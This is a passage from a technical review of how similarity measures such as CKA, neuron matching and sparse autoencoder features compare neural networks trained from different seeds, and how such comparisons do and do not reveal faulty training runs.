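Neuron matching can fail for a simpler reason. Suppose that a layer has $m$ uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and that a second network has the same layer after a rotation that spreads each neuron evenly over $m$ new ones. The distances between inputs don't change, so CKA is exactly 1. But the correlation between any neuron and its best counterpart is only

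$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen. With four or more neurons, none would have a counterpart above the threshold of 0.5 in the table. The two networks contain the same information about the inputs and arrange the inputs identically, but they use different coordinates. Rotation cannot explain the low scores of Wang and colleagues, however, because the neurons of a rotated layer can reproduce the original neurons exactly.

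Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured the effect of coordinates in image classifiers. They trained three copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for the test images. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ list the activations of neuron $j$ in two of the networks. Agreement per dimension is the average correlation

$$\frac{\operatorname{corr}(a_1, b_1) + \operatorname{corr}(a_2, b_2) + \cdots + \operatorname{corr}(a_{512}, b_{512})}{512}.$$

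Li and Ni then used half of the images to find the rotation or reflection that best fits one network's activations to another's, as in Procrustes distance, and measured the agreement on the other half.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement per dimension, before alignment | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Agreement per dimension, after alignment | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| Linear CKA | 0.924 | 0.852 |

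Measuring on separate images matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, enough to make the layers look more alike than they are on the images used for the fit. The high scores on new images show that the networks share most of the layer's structure. The closeness of 0.902 and 0.924 means little, because agreement per dimension and CKA are different quantities.

The score of 0.005 exaggerates how much individual neurons disagree, because Li and Ni compared neurons by position and the order of neurons is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons is also a kind of rotation or reflection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would come from reordering alone.

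Li and Ni also explain why the coordinates are not completely arbitrary. The output weights could cancel any rotation of the last hidden layer, but this network produces that layer by setting negative values to zero and then averaging. The layer's activations are therefore never negative, whereas a rotated version would usually have some negative values. This makes some coordinates easier for the network to learn than others, which may be one reason why some neurons have close counterparts in other networks.

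### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested how closely individual neurons match across language models. They used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, and recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they searched every layer of the other four for the most correlated neuron.

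The best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat with any neuron by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after applying an approximately random rotation to each layer of the other models. This preserves nearly all the information in the layer but scrambles its coordinates. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m} \right),$$

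where $m$ runs over the other four models, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with the $j$-th coordinate after the rotation. If the models shared their geometry but had unrelated coordinates, the excess would be close to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The figure was 4.16% for a copy of GPT-2 small and 1.26% for Pythia-160M, a model from another family. These percentages can't be compared directly with those in the table for image classifiers, because that test didn't subtract a baseline and was therefore less strict.

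The few universal neurons don't seem to be chance matches between one pair of models. For a typical neuron, the best correlation differed by only 0.049 between the most and least similar of the other four copies. Universal neurons were usually inactive but sometimes strongly active, and most had a clear meaning. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. A neuron's best counterpart tended to lie at a similar depth, which is further evidence that corresponding layers perform similar functions even though most of their neurons don't match.

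*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) traces universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common during training, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. Removing universal neurons significantly raised the models' loss.

### Features in separately trained language models

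A neuron may have no counterpart in another network because it combines several features that the other network combines differently. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which a single neuron is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A second network could have all four features but spread them over other neurons.

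A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such features. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active for any one input. For a list of activations $h$, it calculates

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the layer's activation space. These directions form the autoencoder's dictionary. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$, while the function $\phi$, sometimes with a penalty, keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero and penalizes large values of $z$. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

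Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small Transformer into more than 4,000 features. The researchers then trained a second Transformer with the same architecture and data but a different seed, and trained another autoencoder on it. Because the two networks have different coordinates, they compared features by how strongly they responded to the same text rather than by direction, and paired each feature with the most correlated one in the other network. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons paired the same way.

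Features therefore seem to recur across seeds more reliably than neurons. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because each feature had about eight times as many candidate matches as each neuron. A larger pool raises the best correlation even when the candidates are unrelated, and the researchers did not subtract a random baseline, which Gurnee and colleagues later did.

Two features that respond to the same text can also appear to have different effects. The activations of an Arabic script feature and its counterpart had a correlation of 0.91, but the features' direct effects on the scores of all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Most of those tokens were very unlikely to come next. When the researchers accounted for which token actually came next, features with similar activations also tended to have similar effects.

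### Retraining only the autoencoder

The features in *Towards monosemanticity* came from two networks and two autoencoders, so a feature could lack a match because the networks differed or because the autoencoders did. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the network fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They trained both autoencoders on the same activations in the same order.

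Because the two autoencoders describe the same layer of the same network, Paulo and Belrose could compare the directions of the features. They paired the features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and once with the corresponding weights in $W_{\text{enc}}$. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in one with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model.

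Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features still seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match under another seed responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

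Other papers found very different rates of agreement. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2026) trained an autoencoder with only 15 features on a language model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its reasoning, then retrained it five times and compared every pair of runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) compared three seeds on the smallest Pythia model, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. All three papers required a cosine similarity of about 0.7 for two features to match, but they differed in how many other runs had to contain the feature.

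| Study | Network | Features | Runs that must contain a match | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | One other | 93.3% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Both others | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | At least 95% of 95 others | 52% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | One other | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | One other | 30% |

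In the table, agreement falls as the dictionary grows, although the networks and criteria also differ. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend when they changed only the dictionary size on Pythia-160M. A large dictionary can probably divide the same activations in more ways that work about equally well.

Other autoencoder settings matter too. The 64% that Lim and colleagues found is for $k = 64$. The figure fell to 56% at $k = 128$ and to 3% at $k = 256$, where most features were almost never active. In the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the features of a ReLU autoencoder recurred in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a TopK autoencoder with about the same number of active features. The ReLU autoencoder also reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89%. Both autoencoders were trained on the same network, so the difference of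 29 percentage points does not reflect a difference in what the network had learned.

The lowest agreement comes from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of language models with some of their weights removed. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a match between two autoencoder seeds, where a match is a pair of features that are each other's nearest neighbour and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Requiring one-to-one pairs probably explains little of the low agreement, because Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches with and without that requirement. The amount of training may explain more, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases agreement.

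### What happens to the missing features

Gerasimov and colleagues found that features tended to recur in nearly all runs or in almost none. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5% of the other runs. These features were active less often and usually responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

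The unstable features of different runs still occupied much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one autoencoder's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among the unstable features of other autoencoders. The autoencoders divided this shared region into different features, much as two networks can share a layer's geometry but use different neurons for it.

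Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example, in which they generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. A feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real language model.

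A feature that recurs in another run seems to be the same feature, and not just a nearby direction. Lim and colleagues measured how similarly matched features responded to the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. They could also predict from a single run which features would recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a model based on six simple statistics ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, which was the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

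### Separating the networks from the tool

Neuron matching doesn't use an extraction tool, so the neurons without counterparts that Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues found reflect real differences between networks. But these may only be differences in coordinates, because a network can have the feature without having a matching neuron. When researchers retrain only the autoencoder, all of the disagreement comes from the tool. The 30% match on Llama 3 8B is therefore not evidence that two copies of Llama trained from different seeds would share only 30% of their features.

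Comparing features across networks requires a control. A researcher can train two autoencoders with different seeds on network A and one on network B, then compare features by their activations on the same text. Suppose 45% of features match between the two autoencoders on A, and 43% match between A and B. Almost all the disagreement then comes from the autoencoders. If only 15% matched between A and B, the networks themselves would probably differ, at least in the features this kind of autoencoder can find.

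*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a control of this kind. Two autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70m had an average similarity of 0.376, whereas an autoencoder compared with itself scores 1. A similar score between two different networks would therefore not be evidence that the networks disagree. The control has to use the same kind of network as the main comparison because the baseline score can vary with the network. Two autoencoders on a one-layer model trained on simple stories, for example, scored 0.8 by SVCCA.

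The control also needs autoencoders with different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers. Training on data in the same order may have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept the order fixed, so autoencoders that also differ in data order may agree even less than the table shows.

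## What low similarity has shown about faulty training

Few studies have compared the layers of a run known to be faulty with those of healthy runs that differ only in seed. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that researchers damaged or varied on purpose, by shuffling the labels, changing the learning rate or adding too many layers. The best-documented accidental faults are two language model runs that became unstable. Researchers identified both from their weights and outputs, without comparing layers.

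### Shuffled labels

A data-loading error could pair each training image with another image's label. A large enough network can memorize the wrong pairs, so its training loss still falls to nearly zero and doesn't reveal the error. Morcos and colleagues deliberately created this situation by training five networks on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels.

Their results imply that if one run in a group had this fault, its early layers would match those of the healthy runs and its later layers would not. Morcos and colleagues suggest that early layers detect simple features, such as edges, which a classifier needs whatever the labels are. Comparing only the early layers would therefore miss the fault. If every run had the fault, the later layers would still agree less than usual, but a researcher would need a seed baseline from older, healthy runs to notice.

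How similar the networks' outputs were depended on the images used to compare them. On the training images, the five networks trained on shuffled labels had nearly identical outputs, because they had all memorized the same labels. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels had similar outputs. Comparing the faulty networks' outputs with one another on training images alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

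Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA, which did no better than chance when Kornblith and colleagues tried to match the layers of small convolutional networks. That failure probably doesn't undermine this result, because flattening gave those layers thousands of activations per image, whereas Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's output over the whole image, which left at most 512 columns. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, unrelated layers of that width would have a mean squared correlation of only about 0.01. Plain CCA showed the same broad difference between the groups, but it didn't show that the networks trained on true labels became more alike in their last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distance, which don't allow for differences in coordinates, did not separate the groups.

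Test accuracy would also reveal this fault, because a network that has memorized random labels can only guess on new images. But the layer comparison needs no correct labels, and it shows that the early layers are still normal. Even the healthy networks were well short of perfect agreement in their later layers, so a low score there means little without a baseline measured on healthy runs.

### Agreement and accuracy

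Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between networks, which they calculated from training images alone. They raised the possibility that disagreement between seeds might predict poor accuracy, which would let researchers spot bad runs without test data.

Their experiment doesn't support using distance this way for runs of a single recipe. They trained five networks at each of thirteen widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters. Wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so differences in width could produce the whole correlation between accuracy and similarity. The experiment doesn't show whether the least accurate of five equally wide networks is also the furthest from the other four.

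The link between width and agreement looks real. A wide layer and a narrow one can get different CCA scores just because of their size, so Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the last layer of every network, as many as the narrowest network had. As width increased, the distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The distance between untrained networks fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the extra agreement in wide networks comes from training.

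The *ReSi* benchmark came closer to testing whether similarity can identify a faulty run. Within its groups of networks that differed only in seed, similarity predicted accuracy poorly, partly because accuracy hardly varied. A run with accuracy ten percentage points lower might be much easier to detect, but those groups weren't designed to include one.

### Runs with the wrong learning rate

Another experiment by Morcos and colleagues comes closest to showing that comparing layers can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in accuracy. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using different starting weights and learning rates, and calculated the distance between the eighth layers of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very unlike the other four. All 200 networks had similar training loss,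 and many had similar test accuracy.

Suppose someone trains ten copies of a network and mistypes the learning rate for one. That copy could finish with normal loss and accuracy, yet its layers could differ from those of the other nine by more than a change of seed would explain.

The clusters are unlikely to be an artefact of CCA, because a different method had already produced almost exactly the same five groups. In an earlier study, Morcos and other researchers deleted filters from the same networks, measured how well each network still performed, and grouped the networks by their robustness to deletion and their error on new images. The differences between layers therefore correspond to a difference in behaviour, though one that appears only in damaged networks.

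The distances show that two networks belong to different groups, but not which group is better or whether any of the 200 networks was faulty. Networks trained with different learning rates can all be good. The clusters are also easier to see with 200 networks, which give 19,900 pairs to compare. A researcher with one new run and three older ones would see only a few low scores. Morcos and colleagues did not measure how often a single run with the wrong learning rate would fall outside the range of healthy runs with different seeds.

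The result means that a seed baseline holds for only one learning rate. If the learning rate changes after the baseline is measured, every later run could look faulty.

### Layers that add nothing

High similarity was the warning sign in Kornblith and colleagues' example of excess depth. They repeated the layers of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but the larger multiples reduced it. At eight times the depth, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one.

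Layers could still have made small but useful improvements despite high CKA between them, so Kornblith and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer. Probe accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one it stopped rising less than halfway through. The remaining layers did not make the classes any easier to separate linearly.

Comparing corresponding layers between two seeds, instead of layers within one network, could easily have missed the problem. Two networks with eight times the depth might both have the same redundant layers and therefore show high similarity at every position.

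The layer-matching test would probably have given a low accuracy. Suppose a network has 70 layers, of which the last 40 are indistinguishable from one another and the other 30 are distinct. A perfect measure would match the 30 distinct layers and get about one of the other 40 right by luck, for an accuracy of about 44%. Someone who assumed that the networks were sound would blame the measure. A table of the similarities between all pairs of layers in one network would show the real cause.

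The expected pattern in such a table depends on the architecture. In the networks with residual connections that they examined, Kornblith and colleagues found a grid rather than a redundant stretch. Activations recorded after a residual connection resembled one another, while activations recorded between those points did not. This pattern comes from the design of the network, but a researcher who expected similarity to fall smoothly with distance between layers might mistake it for a fault.

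### A classifier that failed to learn

*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2026) compared a "good" and a "bad" copy of the same vision Transformer, both trained on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The bad copy had a much higher learning rate. Its loss barely moved, and its accuracy stayed very low.

For each network, they calculated the cosine similarity between the output weights of every pair of classes, rather than comparing the two copies' activations. This produced a 100-by-100 table showing which classes the network treats as alike. Like a table of distances between inputs, it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. They also made a table of how often the network mistook each class for each other class, and a third of how closely the classes are related in WordNet, a database that organizes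 English words by meaning.

In the good network, the similarities between output weights agreed well with WordNet and with the network's mistakes. Agreement rose quickly early in training, then declined slightly and levelled off. In the bad network, it jumped briefly, dropped, then rose slowly until the end, but stayed much lower. The bad network's mistakes were also close to random. When Filus and Żarski ranked the other classes by their similarity to the correct one, the bad network's wrong answers were about halfway down the list on average, while those of the accurate networks were much nearer the top.

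Some summary numbers would have misled a researcher who relied on them. The average similarity between classes followed nearly the same curve in both networks, so it gave almost no sign that one had failed. One alignment score even ended higher for the bad network. Filus and Żarski suggest that the good network made so few mistakes that its table of confusions was nearly empty, which lowered its score.

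This evidence comes from one pair of networks, and the loss curve already made the failure obvious. Filus and Żarski propose using their scores as an early indicator of trouble, but the comparison doesn't test whether the scores would reveal a problem before the loss did. It also lacks several networks that trained well from different seeds, so we can't tell how much the curves of two good networks would normally differ.

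### Two unstable language model runs

Real training failures are harder to study because few organizations publish many complete runs of the same recipe. Van der Wal and colleagues did publish their fifty runs, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had loss spikes and low final accuracy.

To see how these runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues calculated 14 statistics of the weights and constants at each checkpoint, including their variance and the spread of the weight matrices' singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states. Fitting the model to the sequence of statistics gives an estimate of those states and of how runs move between them.

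The healthy runs passed through five states, numbered 0 to 4, in order. Seeds 3 and 4 entered state 2 too early. They then jumped to state 4 instead of making the usual move to state 3, in which the size and variance of the weights fall. Their largest singular values and the spread of their singular values increased during the jump. They later went back to state 0, and the spread then fell sharply at about the same time as their performance.

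The two runs departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. This would be hard to use as an early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues identified the states from complete runs, including later checkpoints in which the damage was plain. Someone watching a new run would not have those checkpoints. When the researchers tried to predict a run's final accuracy from only part of its sequence, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) for a reliable answer. A spike in the loss, by contrast, is visible as soon as it happens.

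Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each complete run spent in each of five states, then used the counts in a linear regression to predict final accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter model, the counts explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy between seeds. Seed 4 had by far the lowest predicted value, at −2.80, followed by seed 3 at −0.57. The other eight were all between 0.29 and 0.49.

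The 99% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only ten runs. The five counts always add up to the number of checkpoints, so only four can vary freely, and four unrelated predictors would explain about 44% (4/9) of the variance among ten runs by chance. For the four smaller sizes, which had no unstable runs, the counts explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3% of the variance, an average of 46%. The method seems to separate broken runs from sound ones, but there is little sign that it can rank the sound ones.

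The states also carried over between model sizes, which is a more useful result. van der Wal and colleagues fitted the hidden Markov model to runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters and used it to label the checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter runs. The counts still explained 96% or 97% of the variance. They explained only 18% when the model was fitted to the smallest runs, which had 14 million parameters. If this holds for other recipes, researchers could learn what a healthy run looks like from smaller models that are cheaper to train. The evidence still comes from the same two unstable runs.

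The cause of the instability remains unknown. Each seed set both the starting weights and the data, so the 410-million-parameter runs can't show which caused it. Six runs in the collection vary only one of the two, but they have 160 million parameters, and no run of that size became unstable.

### Finding the same runs from their outputs

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found that the same two runs stood out without looking at their weights. They gave 10,000 texts to each model and recorded the log probability that the model assigned to each text. For models $i$ and $j$, let $\Delta_s$ be the difference between their log probabilities for text $s$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the average difference over all $N$ texts. Their estimate of the KL divergence amounts to

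$$\text{KL}(p_i, p_j) \approx \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \left(\Delta_s - \bar\Delta\right)^2,$$

which is half the variance of the differences. If the differences on three texts are 2, 0 and −2, the estimate is 1.33. If they are 5, 5 and 5, it is zero. The estimate therefore responds to disagreement about which texts are more probable, and ignores a drop that is equal for every text. The loss would show a drop of that kind.

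Kishino and colleagues converted the results into bits per byte of text to put many kinds of difference on one scale. The table gives the values for the Pythia model family, which includes the fifty runs.

| Comparison | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training (after warm-up) | 0.05–0.1 |
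| Healthy seeds, 410 million parameters, end of training | About 0.1 |
| 410 million against 1 billion parameters, end of training | 0.28 |
| 410 million against 6.9 billion parameters, end of training | 1.7 |

Two healthy seeds thus differ at least as much as two checkpoints of one run that are 1,000 steps apart, but much less than two models of different sizes. Seeds 3 and 4 were both much further from the other seeds than the others were from one another. Kishino and colleagues concluded that KL divergence can also identify outlier runs. Van der Wal and colleagues had already named the two runs, so this wasn't a blind test. But the method needs only the probabilities that each model gives to a set of texts, without fitted states or benchmark questions.

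The result doesn't depend much on the choice of texts from the same source. Divergences between checkpoints measured on a second random set of 10,000 texts had a correlation of 0.99 with those measured on the first. A few odd texts can still distort the divergences. The worst was a meaningless string of repeated symbols, whose probability changed wildly from one checkpoint to the next. Kishino and colleagues removed the 300 most erratic texts, after which removing more made little difference.

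Kishino and colleagues also found that, in the run with one billion parameters, the weights at step 116,000 were abnormally far from those at steps 115,000 and 117,000. They suspect that the checkpoint was saved incorrectly, and they left it out. The training run itself seems to have been fine. A researcher who used this checkpoint in a seed comparison could mistake a damaged file for a failed run. Comparing the checkpoint with its neighbours in the same run is a quick way to find out.

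Distances between weights are useful for this purpose because neighbouring checkpoints are normally close together. Over longer periods, these distances exaggerate how much a model has changed, because much of the movement in the weights has little effect on what the model predicts. Late in the training of the 410-million-parameter model, the squared distance from an earlier checkpoint grew as the number of elapsed steps to the power 1.1 for the weights and 0.15 for the outputs. Ten times as many steps would therefore multiply the squared distance by about 13 for the weights and about 1.4 for the outputs.

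### The missing layer comparison

Both detections of seeds 3 and 4 relied on parameters or outputs, so neither shows that comparing corresponding layers would have worked. The parameter statistics are averages over whole sets of weights, and the output divergence describes only the end result, so neither indicates which layer the problem began in. A large output divergence doesn't prove that the hidden layers differ, since two models could have identical hidden layers and different output weights.

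van der Wal and colleagues did study representations, but in another way. They trained linear probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, on a weighted mixture of all the layers. They then measured the angle between the probes from successive checkpoints of the same run and averaged the results over seeds. The angles shrank to about 20 degrees by the end of training, which suggests that the representations settle down. This method doesn't compare one seed's layers with another's, and the averages don't separate the two unstable runs from the rest.

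A search found no study that compares the layers of these two runs with those of the other eight. The closest published comparison is in *Logic Before Language* (2026), which examines other language models that train first on formal logical derivations and then on ordinary text. It uses three seeds of each model, trained on 10 billion tokens of text, and calculates the CKA between every pair of layers within each network. The tables were almost the same across seeds, with correlations above 0.99.

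Tables like these exposed the redundant layers in the very deep image classifier. They vary so little between healthy seeds that an unusual table could be a sign of a fault. But a match between two tables is weaker evidence than a match between corresponding layers, because two networks could change at the same pace from layer to layer while representing quite different things. The three seeds may also have shared most of their starting weights, since the models kept their main layers from the training on logic and reinitialized only the parts that depend on the vocabulary. *Logic Before Language* also reports no faulty run, so it can't show how a fault would change the table.

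The experiment on the unstable runs would be fairly simple, because the checkpoints are public. Ten seeds give 45 pairs: 28 with two healthy runs, 16 with one healthy and one unstable run, and 1 with two unstable runs. If the 16 mixed pairs had lower CKA than the 28 healthy pairs at some layer before the loss spiked, the check would have given a useful warning. If their CKA fell only after the spike, it would show little beyond what the loss curve already shows, except where the damage was. CKA could also stay high because the largest principal components survived the instability.

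### Comparing runs at the same step

Such an experiment would have to compare checkpoints from the same point in training, because agreement between healthy language models rises and falls as they learn. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this in the same collection of runs. They defined agreement as the negative of the average KL divergence between two seeds' predictions for the next token,

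$$\text{agreement} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid c)\right)\right],$$

where $c$ is the preceding text and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of models from two different seeds. They averaged over contexts from 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on, and found four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
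|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Common tokens, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Tokens that fit the context, in ways that differ by seed |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Tokens that fit the context, increasingly alike |

Agreement is high at step 256 because the models have learned little beyond how common each token is. They then begin to use context, each in its own way. The loss falls throughout, so the models improve at the task while becoming less alike. A researcher who applied a seed baseline from step 256 to healthy runs at step 2,000 would conclude that something had gone badly wrong.

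High agreement can therefore be a sign that the models have learned little. Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models' answers to test questions, where agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect that the models first agreed because they all chose the same wrong answers.

In the last phase, agreement recovered faster among larger models, while the smallest models disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Agreement on common tokens and on words such as "the" levelled off at a fairly high value, but on rare tokens it ended lower than before training began. Comparison texts full of technical terms or names would therefore probably make healthy models look less alike than plain prose would.

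For the largest model, the late agreement between healthy runs may be higher than the average. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 is one of the two unstable runs, so four of the ten pairs in the average include seed 3.

The exact step numbers are also specific to this training recipe. The learning rate gradually increased over the first 1,430 steps, and Fehlauer and colleagues note that this may have affected the early phases. They again saw agreement fall and then slowly recover in a set of BERT models trained from different seeds. They had no checkpoints for those models between the start and step 20,000, so they could not observe the first two phases.

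These phases describe outputs, and the hidden layers may follow a different schedule. In recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, Morcos and colleagues found that early layers reached their final representation before later ones did. Two runs at different stages of training would then differ more in their later layers. Shuffled labels also lowered agreement in the later layers, so a slow run could look like one with corrupted labels.

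Two runs can be at different stages of training even at the same step number. In the runs with 160 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues found that the first change of state always came at step 2,000. At 410 million parameters, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of about 22,600 steps, even after they left out the two unstable seeds. Two healthy runs of that size could therefore be in different states at step 20,000, and a low similarity score between them might mean only that one was ahead.

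## Healthy networks that look dissimilar

Two healthy runs can get a low similarity score even at the same stage of training. In very wide or deep networks, a few unusual images can determine the score across many consecutive layers. More generally, CKA can fall almost to zero when a small group of inputs moves within a layer's activation space, even if the network's output doesn't change. Some tasks also have several good solutions that arrange the inputs differently.

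### Block structure

Wider networks usually agree more closely across seeds, but the trend can reverse when networks are large for their training set. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) on CIFAR-10, with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard number of filters. They trained each size with ten seeds and calculated CKA between every pair of layers.

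Nguyen and colleagues found that as networks grew wider or deeper, many consecutive layers, mostly in the later part of the network, came to have nearly identical representations as measured by CKA. They called this pattern "block structure". It appeared under every seed they examined, although its size and position varied. Networks without residual connections also had it, so those connections cannot be the only cause.

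A 38-layer network of standard width had no block, and its layers matched those of the same architecture trained from another seed about as well as they matched one another. In the wide and deep networks, layers outside the block resembled their counterparts across seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. A seed check on two such networks would give low scores over much of their depth, even though both had trained normally.

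Whether blocks appear depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and reduced the number of training images, blocks appeared in narrower networks that had none when trained on the full set.

### One component in many layers

Inside a block, the first principal component explains most of each layer's variance. In networks without a block, it explains only a small part. This simplifies the formula for CKA in terms of principal components. If the first variances $\lambda_X^1$ and $\lambda_Y^1$ are far larger than the rest, only the pair of first components matters:

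$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\lambda_X^1 \lambda_Y^1 \left(u_X^1 \cdot u_Y^1\right)^2}{\sqrt{(\lambda_X^1)^2}\,\sqrt{(\lambda_Y^1)^2}} = \left(u_X^1 \cdot u_Y^1\right)^2.$$

The vectors $u_X^1$ and $u_Y^1$ contain the inputs' positions along these components. Both have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and CKA is the square of that cosine.

The layers of a block share nearly the same first component, so the squared cosine between their first components is close to 1. Networks trained from different seeds have different first components, so the squared cosine is low, whatever else their layers have in common. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component before calculating CKA, the block nearly disappeared.

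### The images behind the component

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces the first component to a small group of images. These images lie orders of magnitude further from the centre of the component than the median image does. The same few images stand out in every layer of the block, which is why the layers look so alike.

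These dominant images share a simple trait. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same architecture but a different seed, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph tissue, they had features such as clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

To test whether colour alone was enough, Nguyen and colleagues filled a dominant image with the colour of its top left pixel. The plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the original photograph, but a plain white image had much less effect. The second network showed the reverse pattern, and neither network responded strongly to plain green.

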